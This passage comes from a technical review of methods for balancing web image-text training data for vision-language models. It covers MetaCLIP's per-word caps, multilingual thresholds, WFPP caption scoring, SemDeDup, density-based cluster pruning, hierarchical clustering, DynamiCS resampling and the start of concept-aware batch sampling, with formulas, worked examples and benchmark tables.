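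CLIP has some of this structure. With the parts estimated from two combinations per value, CLIP identified colours in some of the datasets with over 90% accuracy but did much worse on other properties, and DINOv2 was best on shapes. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, went on to prove a converse under idealised conditions. If simple classifiers trained on any suitable subset of combinations work equally well on all the rest, the embeddings must be sums of parts, and the directions for different properties must be at right angles. In CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models, sums of parts explained 40% to 60% of the variation in the embeddings, and models with a higher share did better on unseen combinations. This is a correlation across models, but it fits CLIP's mixed results on unusual pairs, since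 an embedding that is only partly a sum of parts would handle some new combinations and fail on others.

A pure sum of parts is the same for a red cube and a blue ball as for a blue cube and a red ball, so it loses track of which colour belongs to which object. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reports that CLIP's way of keeping track does not carry over to unseen combinations. Small CLIP-style models trained from scratch on artificial scenes did learn to match colours to objects, with near-perfect accuracy on objects they had never seen, once training covered enough of the possible objects. The share they needed fell as the number of possible objects grew. This matters for web data, which cannot cover 75% of the combinations.

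Balancing how often single concepts appear does not change which objects usually appear with them. If 60% of ocarina photos show a musician and training samples every ocarina photo ten times as often, 60% of the sampled ocarina photos still show a musician. Changing that share requires choosing image-text pairs by the combinations of objects in them.

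## Capping common concepts by caption text

The oldest large-scale balancing method balances single concepts, using only the captions, by limiting how many pairs each common word or phrase can add to the training set. Radford and colleagues used it in 2021 to assemble the 400 million pairs used to train CLIP. They wrote a list of 500,000 queries, searched web data for captions that contained one, and included up to 20,000 pairs per query. The list consisted of every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, two-word phrases with high pointwise mutual information (PMI), the names of frequently searched Wikipedia articles, and any WordNet concepts not already on the list.

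They published little more than this description. Two years later, researchers at Meta turned it into an open algorithm called MetaCLIP, described in *Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2023). MetaCLIP builds the word list, finds and counts the listed words in captions, then removes some of the pairs whose words are all common.

### From captions to counts

Xu and colleagues rebuilt the list from the same four sources. OpenAI had not given its cut-offs for phrases and article titles, so they chose values that brought the total to exactly 500,000 entries:

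| Source | Entries |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia words that occur at least 100 times | 251,465 |
| Wikipedia two-word phrases with a high PMI | 100,646 |
| WordNet concepts | 86,654 |
| Titles of frequently viewed Wikipedia articles | 61,235 |

Another experiment used a list of the 500,000 most common terms in the captions themselves. That list was worse because it was full of misspellings and sloppy writing.

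The paper calls the next step substring matching, but the code that Xu published in *substr_matching.py* matches whole words. It separates commas, full stops and a few other marks from the words in a caption, then searches for each entry with a space on either side. The entry "dog" therefore matches "a dog on a beach" but not "dogs" or "chili_dog". Matching is also case-sensitive. When a GitHub user asked about this in *Confusion regarding construction of 400M dataset* (varadgunjal, 2023), one of the developers replied that "DOG" is more likely to come from a bad source such as spam. The step removes captions that match no entry, such as "product-img" and "8533 GOLDEN RIDGE COURT", and keeps about half of the English pairs.

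The first pool had 1.6 billion surviving pairs from Common Crawl, with an average of 3.5 matches per caption. Match counts were very uneven across entries. "Of" matched 120 million captions and "photo" matched 54 million, while 114,000 entries matched none. Only 16,000 entries, 3.2% of the list, had more than 20,000 matches each, but they accounted for 94.5% of all matches.

### Keeping a pair with probability t/count

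Let n(e) be the number of captions that match entry e, and let t be the threshold. Each entry gets the probability

$$p(e)=\min\left(1,\frac{t}{n(e)}\right)$$

The program goes through the pairs one by one, draws a random number for each entry in the caption, and keeps the pair if at least one draw succeeds. The chance of keeping a pair is therefore

$$1-\prod_{e}\big(1-p(e)\big)$$

where the product runs over all entries in its caption. This needs only one table of counts, so it works on billions of pairs. It also needs no images, so Xu and colleagues could run it before downloading them, which cut the number of downloads by about 77%.

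Take two real entries, "photo" with 54 million matches and "bandages" with 12,000, and a threshold of 20,000:

| Caption | Chance through "photo" | Chance through "bandages" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "photo" | 0.037% | none | kept once in 2,700 times |
| "bandages" | none | 100% | always kept |
| "bandages photo" | 0.037% | 100% | always kept |

The third caption shows why the result is flatter but not uniform. Suppose 3,000 of the bandage captions also contain "photo". The program keeps all of them, in addition to the roughly 20,000 captions kept by the draw for "photo", so "photo" has about 23,000. Every other rare entry that shares captions with "photo" raises the count further.

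Xu and colleagues write that only 20,000 captions with "photo" remain, but their algorithm doesn't enforce this, and their totals suggest a much higher number. The balanced set has 400 million pairs. At the pool's average of 3.5 matches per pair, that makes 1.4 billion matches. (The real figure is probably higher, because captions with more matches are more likely to be kept.) About 320 million of these belong to entries below the threshold, which keep all their matches. That leaves almost 1.1 billion for the 16,000 common entries, or about 68,000 each, down from 334,000 in the pool but well above 20,000. The common entries still have over three-quarters of all matches.

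Capping only removes pairs with common concepts, so it doesn't add examples of rare ones. "Kunta Kinte" has 201 matches both before and after the cap.

### How much balancing adds

To separate the effects of the steps, Xu and colleagues trained the same ViT-B/32 on five versions of the data, always with 12.8 billion samples seen:

| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| unfiltered web pairs | 1.1 billion | 54.1% |
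| English captions only | 400 million | 57.4% |
| matched to the list, not balanced | 400 million | 60.8% |
| matched to the list, not balanced | 1.6 billion | 61.9% |
| matched and balanced | 400 million | 65.5% |

Matching adds 3.4 points, and balancing adds another 4.7. The balanced set outperforms the full pool it came from, which has four times as many pairs.

The fixed training budget explains much of this. With 1.6 billion pairs, the model trains on each pair 8 times, so it sees the 12,000 bandage pairs 96,000 times in total. A random quarter of the pool has about 3,000 bandage pairs, each shown 32 times, for the same total. The balanced set keeps all 12,000 and shows each 32 times, for a total of 384,000. The two unbalanced sets differ fourfold in distinct pairs but by only 1.1 points in accuracy, so training more often on rare concepts probably matters more here than having more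 distinct pairs.

But balancing also changes the quality of the captions. Annotators scored 100 random pairs from each set on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average score for how well the text fits the image rose from 3.72 to 4.41 with balancing. In the paper's examples, the cap removed bare captions such as "desk" and "beach" and kept a long description of a frittata with caramelised onions. This experiment can't separate the two effects, so some of the 4.7 points may come from more informative captions rather than a flatter distribution.

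Compared with the full pool, balancing raised accuracy on birds from 50.8% to 63.4% and on aircraft from 19.9% to 26.8%. But it lowered accuracy on cars from 77.0% to 70.7%, on traffic signs from 41.4% to 35.8%, and on handwritten digits from 58.2% to 41.5%. The drop on digits may be because the strings "1" and "2" are among the twenty most common entries, so the cap removes many captions with digits in them. Averaged over 26 tests, balancing gained 1.6 points, much less than on ImageNet.

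Xu and colleagues also compared their models with OpenAI's, using the same training setup:

| Model | OpenAI's CLIP | MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 63.4% | 65.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.3% | 70.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.5% | 76.2% |

This shows that the reconstruction works, but it is not evidence for balancing, since OpenAI capped its data too. The difference must come from the source of the pairs or from details that OpenAI never published. The source matters. When Xu and colleagues used their algorithm to select a billion pairs from the unfiltered DataComp pool, a ViT-B/32 trained on them reached 65.4%, compared with 67.3% for one trained on a billion pairs from their own crawl.

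A variant called online balancing keeps the whole pool and applies the same sampling probabilities during training, so the model sees different "photo" pairs on each pass but the same "bandages" pairs every time. It did slightly better than the fixed subset, reaching 66.1% on ImageNet.

The rule transfers easily to other data. *MicroCLIP* (2026) applies it to microscopy images with a threshold of 5,000, counting combinations of cell structure and cell line instead of words, as MetaCLIP does. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports that balancing concepts in pairs from Facebook and Instagram improved a ViT-B by 7.3% on ImageNet, measured with a simple classifier trained on the model's embeddings.

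### Choosing the threshold

OpenAI's threshold of 20,000 was a good choice, but accuracy was not very sensitive to it. Thresholds of 15,000 and 35,000 changed ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.1 points and lowered the average over 26 tests by 0.7 and 0.4 points, respectively.

A threshold does depend on the size of the pool, because every entry has more matches in a larger one. Xu and colleagues collected a second pool of 10.7 billion matched pairs and tried two thresholds. The first was 20,000 again, which left 1 billion pairs. The second was 170,000, which left 2.5 billion. They chose 170,000 to preserve the tail share, meaning the share of all matches that belong to entries below the threshold. In the first pool, a threshold of 20,000 gives a tail share of about 6%, and in the second pool it takes 170,000 to give the same. These are the results for a ViT-L/14, again with 12.8 billion samples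 seen:

| Training data | 26 tests | ImageNet | Birds | Aircraft | Cars | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million pairs, t = 20,000 | 67.1% | 76.2% | 75.9% | 40.4% | 84.7% | 62.0% |
| 1 billion pairs, t = 20,000 | 70.2% | 79.0% | 83.1% | 48.9% | 86.5% | 65.9% |
| 2.5 billion pairs, t = 170,000 | 69.8% | 79.2% | 80.1% | 44.6% | 88.7% | 68.1% |

The lower threshold is better for birds and aircraft, and the higher one for cars and textures. The training budget may again explain this, since each rare pair appears about 13 times in training with the set of 1 billion and only 5 times with the set of 2.5 billion. ImageNet results barely differ between the two thresholds. The 6% rule thus reproduces OpenAI's mix at a larger scale, but there is no evidence that 6% is the best share. A lower threshold is probably better for someone who cares mostly about rare species.

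### Other languages

MetaCLIP keeps only English captions and so discards about 60% of the pairs. Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) extended the method to other languages in *MetaCLIP 2*. They built a separate word list for each language from Wikipedias in 329 languages and WordNet databases in 31. They used existing tools to split the Wikipedia text into words for languages written without spaces between them, such as Chinese and Thai. Yih (2026), in *MetaCLIP*, adds that no language may have more entries from a source than English has.

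The program first detects a caption's language and then searches only that language's list. Otherwise, if the search ignored capitals, the German word "mit" ("with") would count as a mention of the university MIT. Hundreds of languages have many such clashes between them.

Each language also needs its own threshold. Tuning hundreds of them by hand is impractical, so Chuang and colleagues apply the 6% tail share to every language. Suppose a language has five entries with 10, 20, 30, 400 and 540 matches. The three rarest have 60 of the 1,000 matches, or 6%, so the threshold is 30. The two common entries then get sampling probabilities of 30/400 and 30/540, or 7.5% and 5.6%. The English threshold of 170,000 would leave all five entries uncapped.

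They tested the steps with a ViT-B/32, using ImageNet in English and a version with class names translated into 280 languages:

| Captions and word lists | English | 280 languages |
|---|---|---|
| English captions, English list | 67.5% | not reported |
| all captions, English list | 66.9% | not reported |
| all captions, one merged list | 62.1% | 31.2% |
| separate lists, same threshold | 61.1% | 31.5% |
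| separate lists, separate thresholds | 64.7% | 31.5% |

Separate thresholds raised the English score by 3.6 points but left the multilingual score unchanged, which is odd for a method meant to balance the other languages. A likely reason is that these models all trained on the same number of samples, so every non-English pair took the place of an English one. Lower thresholds for smaller languages remove many of their common pairs, which leaves more room for English. The table does not show that balancing within a language helps that language, and Chuang and colleagues report no uncapped run that could show it.

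None of these multilingual versions caught up with the English-only model. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by training larger models for longer. Their final dataset has about 5 billion pairs, of which their conference slides put about 2 billion in English, and they raised the samples seen from 13 to 29 billion so that the model would see as much English as before. These are their results for the larger models:

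| Model | Data | Samples seen | ImageNet | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | English | 13 billion | 79.5% | not reported |
| ViT-L/14 | all languages | 29 billion | 78.8% | not reported |
| ViT-H/14 | English | 13 billion | 80.4% | 52.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | all languages | 13 billion | 79.5% | 65.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | all languages | 29 billion | 81.3% | 69.0% |

The gain on ImageNet is small and took more than twice the training, so it doesn't show that worldwide data is better for English tests with the same amount of training. The landmark result is much more convincing, since switching to all languages raised accuracy by 13 points with the same number of samples. People tend to caption photos of temples and town halls in the local language, so an English filter removes a large share of the examples of such places. On the translated ImageNet, the largest model scored 50.2%, against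 46.4% for the best multilingual version of SigLIP.

### Scoring captions without a word list

Liang and Larson (2024), in *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Pre-Training...*, dropped the word list altogether. Their method, WFPP, scores every caption by how common its words are. Let f(w) be a word's share of all the words in the dataset. Each word then gets a value

$$P(w)=1-\sqrt{\frac{t}{f(w)}}$$

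which is close to 1 for very common words. Here t is 10⁻⁷ and has nothing to do with MetaCLIP's threshold. The score of a caption with n words is

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\Big(1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i)\Big)$$

and WFPP keeps the captions with the highest scores. In CC-12M, "a", "picture" and "of" have values of 0.998, 0.986 and 0.998. "Dog" has 0.988 and "barcode" 0.834. The score of "a picture of dog" is therefore 0.008 and that of "a picture of barcode" 0.045, so the barcode has priority.

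Liang and Larson compared the two methods on CC-3M, of which they could still download 2.7 million pairs. Each method selected half of the data, and they trained a ViT-B/16 on each subset for 30 epochs. They then trained some of the models for one more epoch on the full dataset.

| Training data | ImageNet | After one epoch on everything |
|---|---|---|
| random half | 11.5% | 13.1% |
| half chosen by MetaCLIP | 12.9% | 14.8% |
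| half chosen by WFPP | 13.4% | 15.1% |
| 80% chosen by WFPP | 16.7% | 17.9% |
| everything | 17.4% | not applicable |

Both methods beat random selection, but the 0.3 to 0.5 point difference between them is too small to rank them on a single dataset. Both do much worse than training on the full dataset. In MetaCLIP, training on a quarter of the pool beat training on all of it, but here a smaller subset also meant proportionally less training. With only 2.7 million pairs, there are also few redundant ones to remove. The best WFPP model was trained on 80% of the pairs and beat the model trained on all of them by half a point.

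A test on CC-12M gives clearer evidence that pairs with common words in their captions are less useful for training. A model trained on the half that WFPP would keep scored 29.8%, compared with 28.2% for a random half and 21.3% for the half that WFPP would discard.

WFPP has a weakness that MetaCLIP lacks, which is that the rarest words add nothing to a caption's score. It sets P(w) to 1 for any word whose share is below t, which in a dataset of 200 million words means any word that occurs fewer than 20 times. Liang and Larson did this deliberately because they expected such words to matter little, but these words are the extreme tail of the distribution. Halving CC-12M with WFPP reduced the number of words that occur more than five times from about 124,000 to 100,000.

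### Where counting words goes wrong

MetaCLIP balances the words in captions, which leave out most of what the images show. If 10 million photos show men but their captions mention only a town, a wedding or a football match, a cap on "man" does not affect them. The method also cannot handle images without captions, so *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) matches images to concepts by comparing embeddings. Another option is to cap objects detected in the images, although this did worse in a direct comparison than choosing the concepts in each batch.

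Ambiguous words are a second problem. "Google wallet md3", a caption in the MetaCLIP paper, counts towards "wallet", although Google Wallet is a payment service. A word's different meanings also share one quota. If 95% of the captions with "crane" are about construction machines, a random 20,000 of them will include about 1,000 bird captions. Capping would still keep captions that also contain a rare word such as "sandhill", but it would drop most plain ones like "crane at dawn". Concepts with several names or spellings get several quotas instead. "Image" and "image", for example, are separate entries, with 39 million and 48 million matches.

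The third weak point is the list. If it lacks a rare plant's name, the caption "a photo of a" followed by that name matches only "a", "photo" and "of". The program would keep about one in 1,100 such pairs, while random selection would keep one in four. MetaCLIP is therefore far worse than no balancing for concepts missing from the list.

It is hard to say how often this happens. Of ImageNet's 998 distinct class names, 703 are on the list with at least one match. Only one of the 200 names in the bird test is, and none of the 196 car names, which specify the make, model and year. Balancing still helped a great deal with birds, because a caption with only part of a species name, such as "grebe" or "warbler", is kept if that part is a rare enough entry. Car names consist mostly of common words and numbers, which may be why accuracy on cars fell. Some data pipelines now add a second selection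 step based on the images, which doesn't depend on the captions' spelling or vocabulary.

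## Resampling clusters of similar images

Balancing can also use the images alone, without their captions. An image encoder turns every image in the corpus into an embedding, and the k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It starts with k points, assigns each image to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its images, and repeats until the points settle at the centroids of the clusters. The clusters have no labels, but one may hold sunsets over the sea and another tennis players. The training program can then draw fewer images from some clusters and more from others.

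Resampling clusters avoids the main weaknesses of a word list. Crane birds and construction cranes look different, so they should fall into different clusters, and a rare plant counts even if its caption doesn't name it. However, each image belongs to only one cluster, no matter how many objects it shows.

### Removing near-copies

The earliest of these methods for web image-text data only removed repetition. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, looked for images that are almost the same, such as one product photo with different margins on several shopping sites. Their corpus was LAION-440M, a filtered part of LAION-2B. Comparing every image with every other would take about 10¹⁷ comparisons, so they compared images only within clusters, which cut the number to a few trillion. The procedure has three steps:

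1. Embed the images with a CLIP image encoder and sort them into 50,000 clusters.
2. Within each cluster, order the images from the farthest from the centroid to the nearest.
3. Go down the list and remove every image whose cosine similarity to an earlier one is above 1 − ε, where ε is a small threshold.

The published pseudocode compares each image with all earlier ones, including those it has already removed. If B resembles A and C resembles B, the program removes both B and C, even if C looks very different from A. This makes little difference for exact copies, but with a loose similarity threshold, a long chain of gradually changing photos can shrink to a single image.

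Even at a threshold of 0.00095, about 30% of the images had a near-copy. One cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon. Abbas and colleagues then trained a ViT-B/16 for 32 epochs on what was left at each threshold, so a smaller dataset also meant less training. In each cell below, the first figure is for SemDeDup and the second for a random subset:

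| Data kept | ImageNet | Flowers | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68.7% | 67.9% | 81.4% |
| 63% (random: 60%) | 68.7% / 66.1% | 69.8% / 65.4% | 81.4% / 79.3% |
| 40% | 66.9% / 64.8% | 62.2% / 62.4% | 78.1% / 77.7% |
| 20% | 60.2% / 58.9% | 45.2% / 58.2% | 63.3% / 71.6% |

Removing 37% of the data with *SemDeDup* did not reduce performance on ImageNet, and it raised the average over 24 tests from 54.1% to 55.7%. Finding the copies took under 1% of the compute needed for training. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a version for video with 10,000 clusters, which removed about 30% of the training clips and kept the sharpest copy of each.

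The last row of the table shows that aggressive pruning can hurt. SemDeDup still beats random selection on ImageNet, but it is 13 points worse on flowers and 8 points worse on cars. Keeping 20% of the data requires an ε of 0.26, so SemDeDup treats any two images with a similarity above 0.74 as copies. Photos of two related flowers probably often exceed that threshold.

Liang and colleagues write that pruning this hard can eliminate the small clusters that hold rare concepts. They did not measure this, and a plot in *SemDeDup* shows that at loose thresholds the large clusters are the ones that lose most of their images. Pruning is more likely to hurt groups of things that look alike, whether common or rare, but rare groups have fewer images to spare. If 500 photos of night snakes and 500,000 photos of dogs both shrink by 90%, the model still has 50,000 photos of dogs to learn from but only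 50 of night snakes.

### Pruning dense clusters

Removing copies evens out a corpus only as a side effect. In *Effective Pruning of Web-Scale Datasets Based on Complexity of Concept Clusters*, Abbas, Rusak and colleagues (2024) went on to set a quota for every cluster. They built on a method for ImageNet that removed the most typical images, those closest to their cluster centroids. With one cut-off for the whole dataset, that method made the classes much more uneven and lowered accuracy. This is presumably because nearly every image in a tight cluster is close to the centroid, so one cut-off can remove almost the whole cluster.

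Their own method, density-based pruning, starts by removing near-copies, because otherwise the copies pull the centroids towards themselves and the distance to a centroid means little. It then sorts the remaining images into 500 clusters and gives each cluster j a complexity score:

$$C_j = d_{\text{inter},j}\cdot d_{\text{intra},j}$$

Here d_inter is the average cosine distance from the cluster's centroid to its 20 nearest neighbours among the other centroids, and d_intra is the average distance of the cluster's images to their own centroid. A varied cluster far from all others scores high, while a tight cluster with close neighbours scores low. A softmax turns the scores into shares of the target size N:

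$$P_j=\frac{e^{C_j/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{C_i/\tau}},\qquad \tau=0.1$$

Suppose three clusters have scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and N is 1,000. The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, so the quotas are 665, 245 and 90. If the first cluster has only 400 images, it falls 265 short. The program then finds the achievable numbers with the smallest total squared distance from the quotas, which here means splitting the 265 almost equally between the other two clusters, giving 400, 377 and 223. Within each cluster, the program keeps the images farthest from the centroid.

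A ViT-B/32 trained on 112 million pairs selected from the same LAION-440M corpus reached 64.1% on ImageNet, compared with 63.0% when trained on the whole corpus, and used 27.7% of the training compute. The separate quotas helped modestly. The older method needs a rule to keep clusters from disappearing. With a fixed rule, it averaged 48.6% over 38 tests, compared with 49.8% for density-based pruning.

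The method is less suited to rare concepts than these results suggest. After deduplication the corpus had 277 million pairs, so the average cluster had about 554,000 images, and a concept with 100 photos has to share a cluster with other concepts. The quota also doesn't depend on cluster size, except that a cluster can't supply more images than it has. Large clusters lost the most images in practice, but the method guarantees only that a small cluster keeps at least one image. Neither of the two pruning papers includes a test specifically on rare concepts.

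### Clusters of clusters

Another way to balance is to draw the same number of images from every cluster. This doesn't flatten the distribution completely, because k-means places more centroids where there are more images. If dogs fill 500 clusters and ocarinas share one with flutes, equal draws still return at least 500 times as many dogs as ocarinas. *Balancing Web Data Distributions*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls equal draws from plain clusters "a naive way" to balance a dataset.

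The method it describes, by Huy Vo and colleagues at Meta and elsewhere, applies k-means repeatedly, first to the images, then to the resulting centroids, and so on for several levels. Each centroid counts once at the next level, whether it stands for 50 images or 50,000, so the 500 dog centroids tend to merge into a few groups. Sampling then works from the top level down, splitting the target number of images equally among the top groups, then among the clusters inside each.

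*Understanding Ice Crystal Habit Diversity with Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) sorts 3.2 million images of ice crystals into 50,000 clusters, then combines these into 5,000 groups, then 1,000 and finally 200. To sample one million images evenly, each of the 200 top groups would supply 5,000. A top group contains five smaller groups on average, which would supply 1,000 images each. Each of those contains about five more, which would supply 200 each, and each of these contains about ten clusters, which would supply 20 each from an average of 64. The method needs only embeddings, so it isn't limited to images. *MarineSet* (2026) applies it to underwater sound recordings.

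### A share for every cluster size

The methods so far can only remove images. DynamiCS, the method of Liang and colleagues, also repeats them. The researchers embedded the images with DINOv2, a Meta encoder that learned from pictures without captions, and sorted them into 50,000 clusters. In DataComp, the sizes ranged from under 1,000 images to over a million. The number of draws from cluster i in one epoch is

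$$S_i=\frac{c_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j c_j^{\alpha}}\cdot T$$

where c_i is the cluster's size, T is the total number of draws per epoch, and α sets how much of the original skew remains. With α = 1, every image has the same chance, which is uniform sampling. With α = 0, every cluster gets the same number of draws. In between, large clusters still get more draws than small ones, but the gap is narrower.

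Take a corpus of just three clusters, with T equal to half the corpus, as in the main experiments. That makes 505,500 draws. The number in brackets is how often an average image from the cluster appears in one epoch:

| Cluster size | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 168,500 (0.17) | 306,500 (0.31) | 500,000 (0.5) |
| 10,000 | 168,500 (16.9) | 122,000 (12.2) | 5,000 (0.5) |
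| 1,000 | 168,500 (168.5) | 77,000 (77) | 500 (0.5) |

The number of draws from a cluster scales with its size to the power α, so at α = 0.2 a cluster a thousand times larger than another gets only about four times as many draws. An image in the smallest cluster appears 77 times per epoch, while most images in the largest cluster don't appear at all.

Repetition is much milder in a real corpus, where thousands of clusters share the draws. The main dataset, DataComp-DFN, contains 130 million pairs selected from DataComp by a quality filter. Each epoch draws half that number, 65 million, from the 10,808 clusters that remain after a merging step. The average cluster gets about 6,000 draws, so an image in a cluster of 1,000 appears about six times per epoch at α = 0 and probably four or five times at α = 0.2. Over ten epochs, the image appears at least 40 times, compared with five under uniform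 sampling with the same number of draws.

DynamiCS also makes a new random selection in every epoch, so training keeps including new images from a million-image cluster. A fixed selection would permanently exclude most of that cluster.

### How flat the distribution should be

MetaCLIP's cap and density-based pruning both aim for an even distribution. Liang and colleagues argue that the best mix keeps some of the skew, and tested this by varying α in short runs of 106 million samples:

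| α | ImageNet | Let It Wag! |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal clusters) | 38.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.2 | 39.2% | 20.2% |
| 0.4 | 38.2% | 19.6% |
| 0.6 | 36.9% | 17.5% |
| 0.8 | 36.4% | 15.6% |
| 1 (uniform sampling) | 33.8% | 13.4% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 5.1% |

The table strongly supports flattening the distribution a great deal, but only weakly supports stopping short of full flattening. A setting of 0.2 beats full flattening, a setting of 0, by 0.7 points on both tests. Starting from 25,000 or 70,000 clusters instead of 50,000 lowered accuracy on Let It Wag!, the test of rare concepts, by 1.0 and 1.2 points, with no clear trend in the number of clusters. The 0.7-point lead on that test is therefore no larger than the change an unrelated setting can produce. ImageNet accuracy moved by at most 0.2 points in the same comparison, so the lead there is somewhat more reliable.

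The sweep covers less than two epochs, while the longest run has about 39. Longer runs repeat the images in small clusters many more times, and each extra repeat probably helps less. The best α for a long run could therefore be above 0.2, but Liang and colleagues used 0.2 throughout.

Merging similar clusters seems to matter more than the exact value of α. Before sampling, DynamiCS joins clusters whose centroids have a cosine similarity above 0.7, which reduced 50,000 clusters to 10,808. Like clustering the clusters, this keeps a common subject from getting hundreds of separate shares of the sample. ImageNet accuracy was 39.2% with merging and 34.9% without it, the latter only 1.1 points above uniform sampling. Merging therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the gain over uniform sampling in these short runs.

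### What scaling and fresh draws each add

For the main comparison, Liang and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 on DataComp-DFN for 640 million samples at low resolution, then briefly at full resolution. Four versions separate the effect of the cluster shares from that of fresh draws:

| Selection | ImageNet | Let It Wag! |
|---|---|---|
| random half, fixed | 64.5% | 35.5% |
| random half, new each epoch | 66.2% | 36.2% |
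| cluster shares, fixed | 68.0% | 43.7% |
| cluster shares, new each epoch (DynamiCS) | 69.2% | 46.5% |

The headline gains over random sampling are 4.7 points on ImageNet and 11.0 on Let It Wag!. These are the differences between the first and last rows, so they include the benefit of fresh draws. Balancing alone accounts for 3.0 and 10.3 points. On LAION-400M, the full gains were similar, at 5.2 and 10.2 points.

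Fresh draws add only 0.7 points on Let It Wag! without cluster shares but 2.8 points with them, possibly because rare concepts don't always have clusters of their own. A photo of a rare finch may be in a large cluster of garden birds, from which DynamiCS takes few images at a time, and a fixed selection would then exclude it permanently.

Results on individual tests vary widely. Compared with the fixed random half, DynamiCS raised accuracy on birds from 50.7% to 65.2% and on flowers from 70.6% to 75.9%, but lowered it on cars from 83.7% to 74.7%. MetaCLIP's cap also helped birds and hurt cars. The wording of car names could explain MetaCLIP's losses but not those of DynamiCS, which doesn't read captions when it selects images. The simpler explanation for both is that the web is full of car photos, so balancing removes examples that a model needs to tell one year's version of a car from the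 next.

Liang and colleagues also report a run on all of DataComp-DFN without any balancing. With 1.28 billion samples at low resolution in both cases, this gives a fairer comparison than a fixed random half. The retrieval figures are Recall@1, averaged over finding images and finding captions, on COCO and Flickr30k, a similar set of captioned photos:

| Training | ImageNet | Let It Wag! | COCO | Flickr30k |
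|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform sampling | 68.7% | 42.4% | 44.3% | 68.1% |
| DynamiCS | 71.3% | 50.2% | 44.2% | 69.3% |

Retrieval barely changes, as expected from a test built around people, dogs and tables, since balancing makes these appear less often in training. Density-based pruning also did less well on retrieval than on ImageNet. Abbas and colleagues attributed part of that gap to shorter training, after finding that extra training helped retrieval more. Captions probably matter too. A model trained on longer, machine-written captions from the same filtered pool reached 52.2% on COCO with 3.2 billion samples, compared with 46.2% for the longest DynamiCS run.

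With 2.56 billion training samples on LAION-400M, DynamiCS reached 67.5% on ImageNet and 45.5% on Let It Wag! in 299 GPU-hours. A standard model with 12.8 billion samples reached 67.1% and 39.1% in 10,736 GPU-hours. Balancing explains only part of this difference in compute, because most of DynamiCS's training used images with a quarter as many pixels, which take much less compute to process. Preparing the clusters on DataComp-DFN adds about 24 GPU-hours, 17 for embedding the images and 7 for k-means, but later runs can reuse the clusters.

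### Balancing captions and images together

A cap on words and a limit on clusters remove different pairs, so a dataset can use both. Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues (2024), in *DINOv2 Meets Text*, did this for dino.txt, a model that adds a text encoder to a pretrained, frozen DINOv2 image encoder. They started with 2.3 billion pairs from Common Crawl. MetaCLIP's rule for captions kept about 900 million of them per epoch. They also clustered the images at three levels, with 20 million, 800,000 and 80,000 centroids, and randomly dropped images from large clusters, which left 1.5 billion pairs. They trained on the 650 million pairs that passed both rules.

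These totals show that the two rules are nearly independent. If they were unrelated, a pair would pass both with a probability of 0.39 × 0.65, which would leave about 590 million pairs. The real figure is only about a tenth higher, so an unusual caption is weak evidence that its picture is unusual. One caption in the paper reads "Certified pre-owned 2018" and presumably belongs to a picture of a used car. A limit on clusters can count that pair as a car, which a cap on words can't do because the caption doesn't mention one.

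| Balancing | ImageNet | COCO retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| none | 80.3% | 42.9% |
| captions only | 80.8% | 43.9% |
| images only | 80.9% | 43.7% |
| both | 81.4% | 45.4% |

On ImageNet, the combined gain is the sum of the two separate gains. On retrieval, the combination gains 2.5 points, more than the 1.8 points the separate gains add up to. Balancing therefore does not always leave retrieval unchanged.

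All the gains are small compared with the 4.7 points that MetaCLIP's cap added on ImageNet, probably because the image encoder was frozen. Balancing could change only the text encoder and two small trainable layers on top of the image encoder. The ablation did not test rare concepts, where the benefit might have been larger.

### The encoder behind the clusters

Every method here depends on an existing encoder to group similar images, and the grouping strongly affects how often each image is sampled. At α = 0.2, an image in a cluster of 1,000 appears about 250 times as often as one in a cluster of 1,000,000. If the encoder can't distinguish a rare snake from common ones, the snake's photos will end up in a large cluster, and the method will show them less often than uniform sampling would. This is most likely for concepts that were rare in the encoder's training data.

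The evidence on how much the encoder matters is mixed. *SemDeDup* replaced a CLIP model trained on LAION-440M with OpenAI's CLIP, and the final ImageNet accuracy changed only from 66.90% to 66.96%. However, the two models have similar designs and were trained on similar web data, and almost any encoder can find near-copies easily. Density-based pruning, which has to measure how varied a whole cluster is, was more sensitive to the choice of encoder. DINOv2 worked best of the five options tested, which included two text encoders and one that combined image and caption. Abbas and colleagues had tuned the other settings for DINOv2 and kept them fixed across encoders, which may have favoured it.

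Liang and colleagues report results only with DINOv2. They tested the merging threshold only on ImageNet, where values from 0.6 to 0.75 gave almost the same accuracy. Let It Wag! would be a harder test of the threshold because it has many similar birds and aircraft, whose clusters a loose threshold tends to merge. When two species share a cluster, its draws are split between them, and the rarer species gets fewer.

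## Choosing the concepts in each training batch

Capping words and resampling clusters change how often an image-text pair appears in an epoch, but random sampling still determines which pairs share a batch, and the contrastive loss only compares pairs within a batch. Ghosh and colleagues therefore balance each batch. Their method, Concept-Aware Batch Sampling (CABS), draws many more pairs than a training step needs, checks which concepts each image shows, and trains on the 20% that best match the desired mix.

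Researchers call this online curation because it selects pairs during training and discards none permanently. Offline curation, such as MetaCLIP's basic cap, fixes the subset before training. With an online method, changing only the scoring rule gives a different mix, so the same corpus can serve several purposes. CABS reads the concepts from DataConcept, whose 128 million images already have object labels, so it can score pairs during training without running a neural network.

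### Keeping one pair in five

Each training step begins with three operations:

1. Draw a "super-batch" of 20,480 pairs at random.
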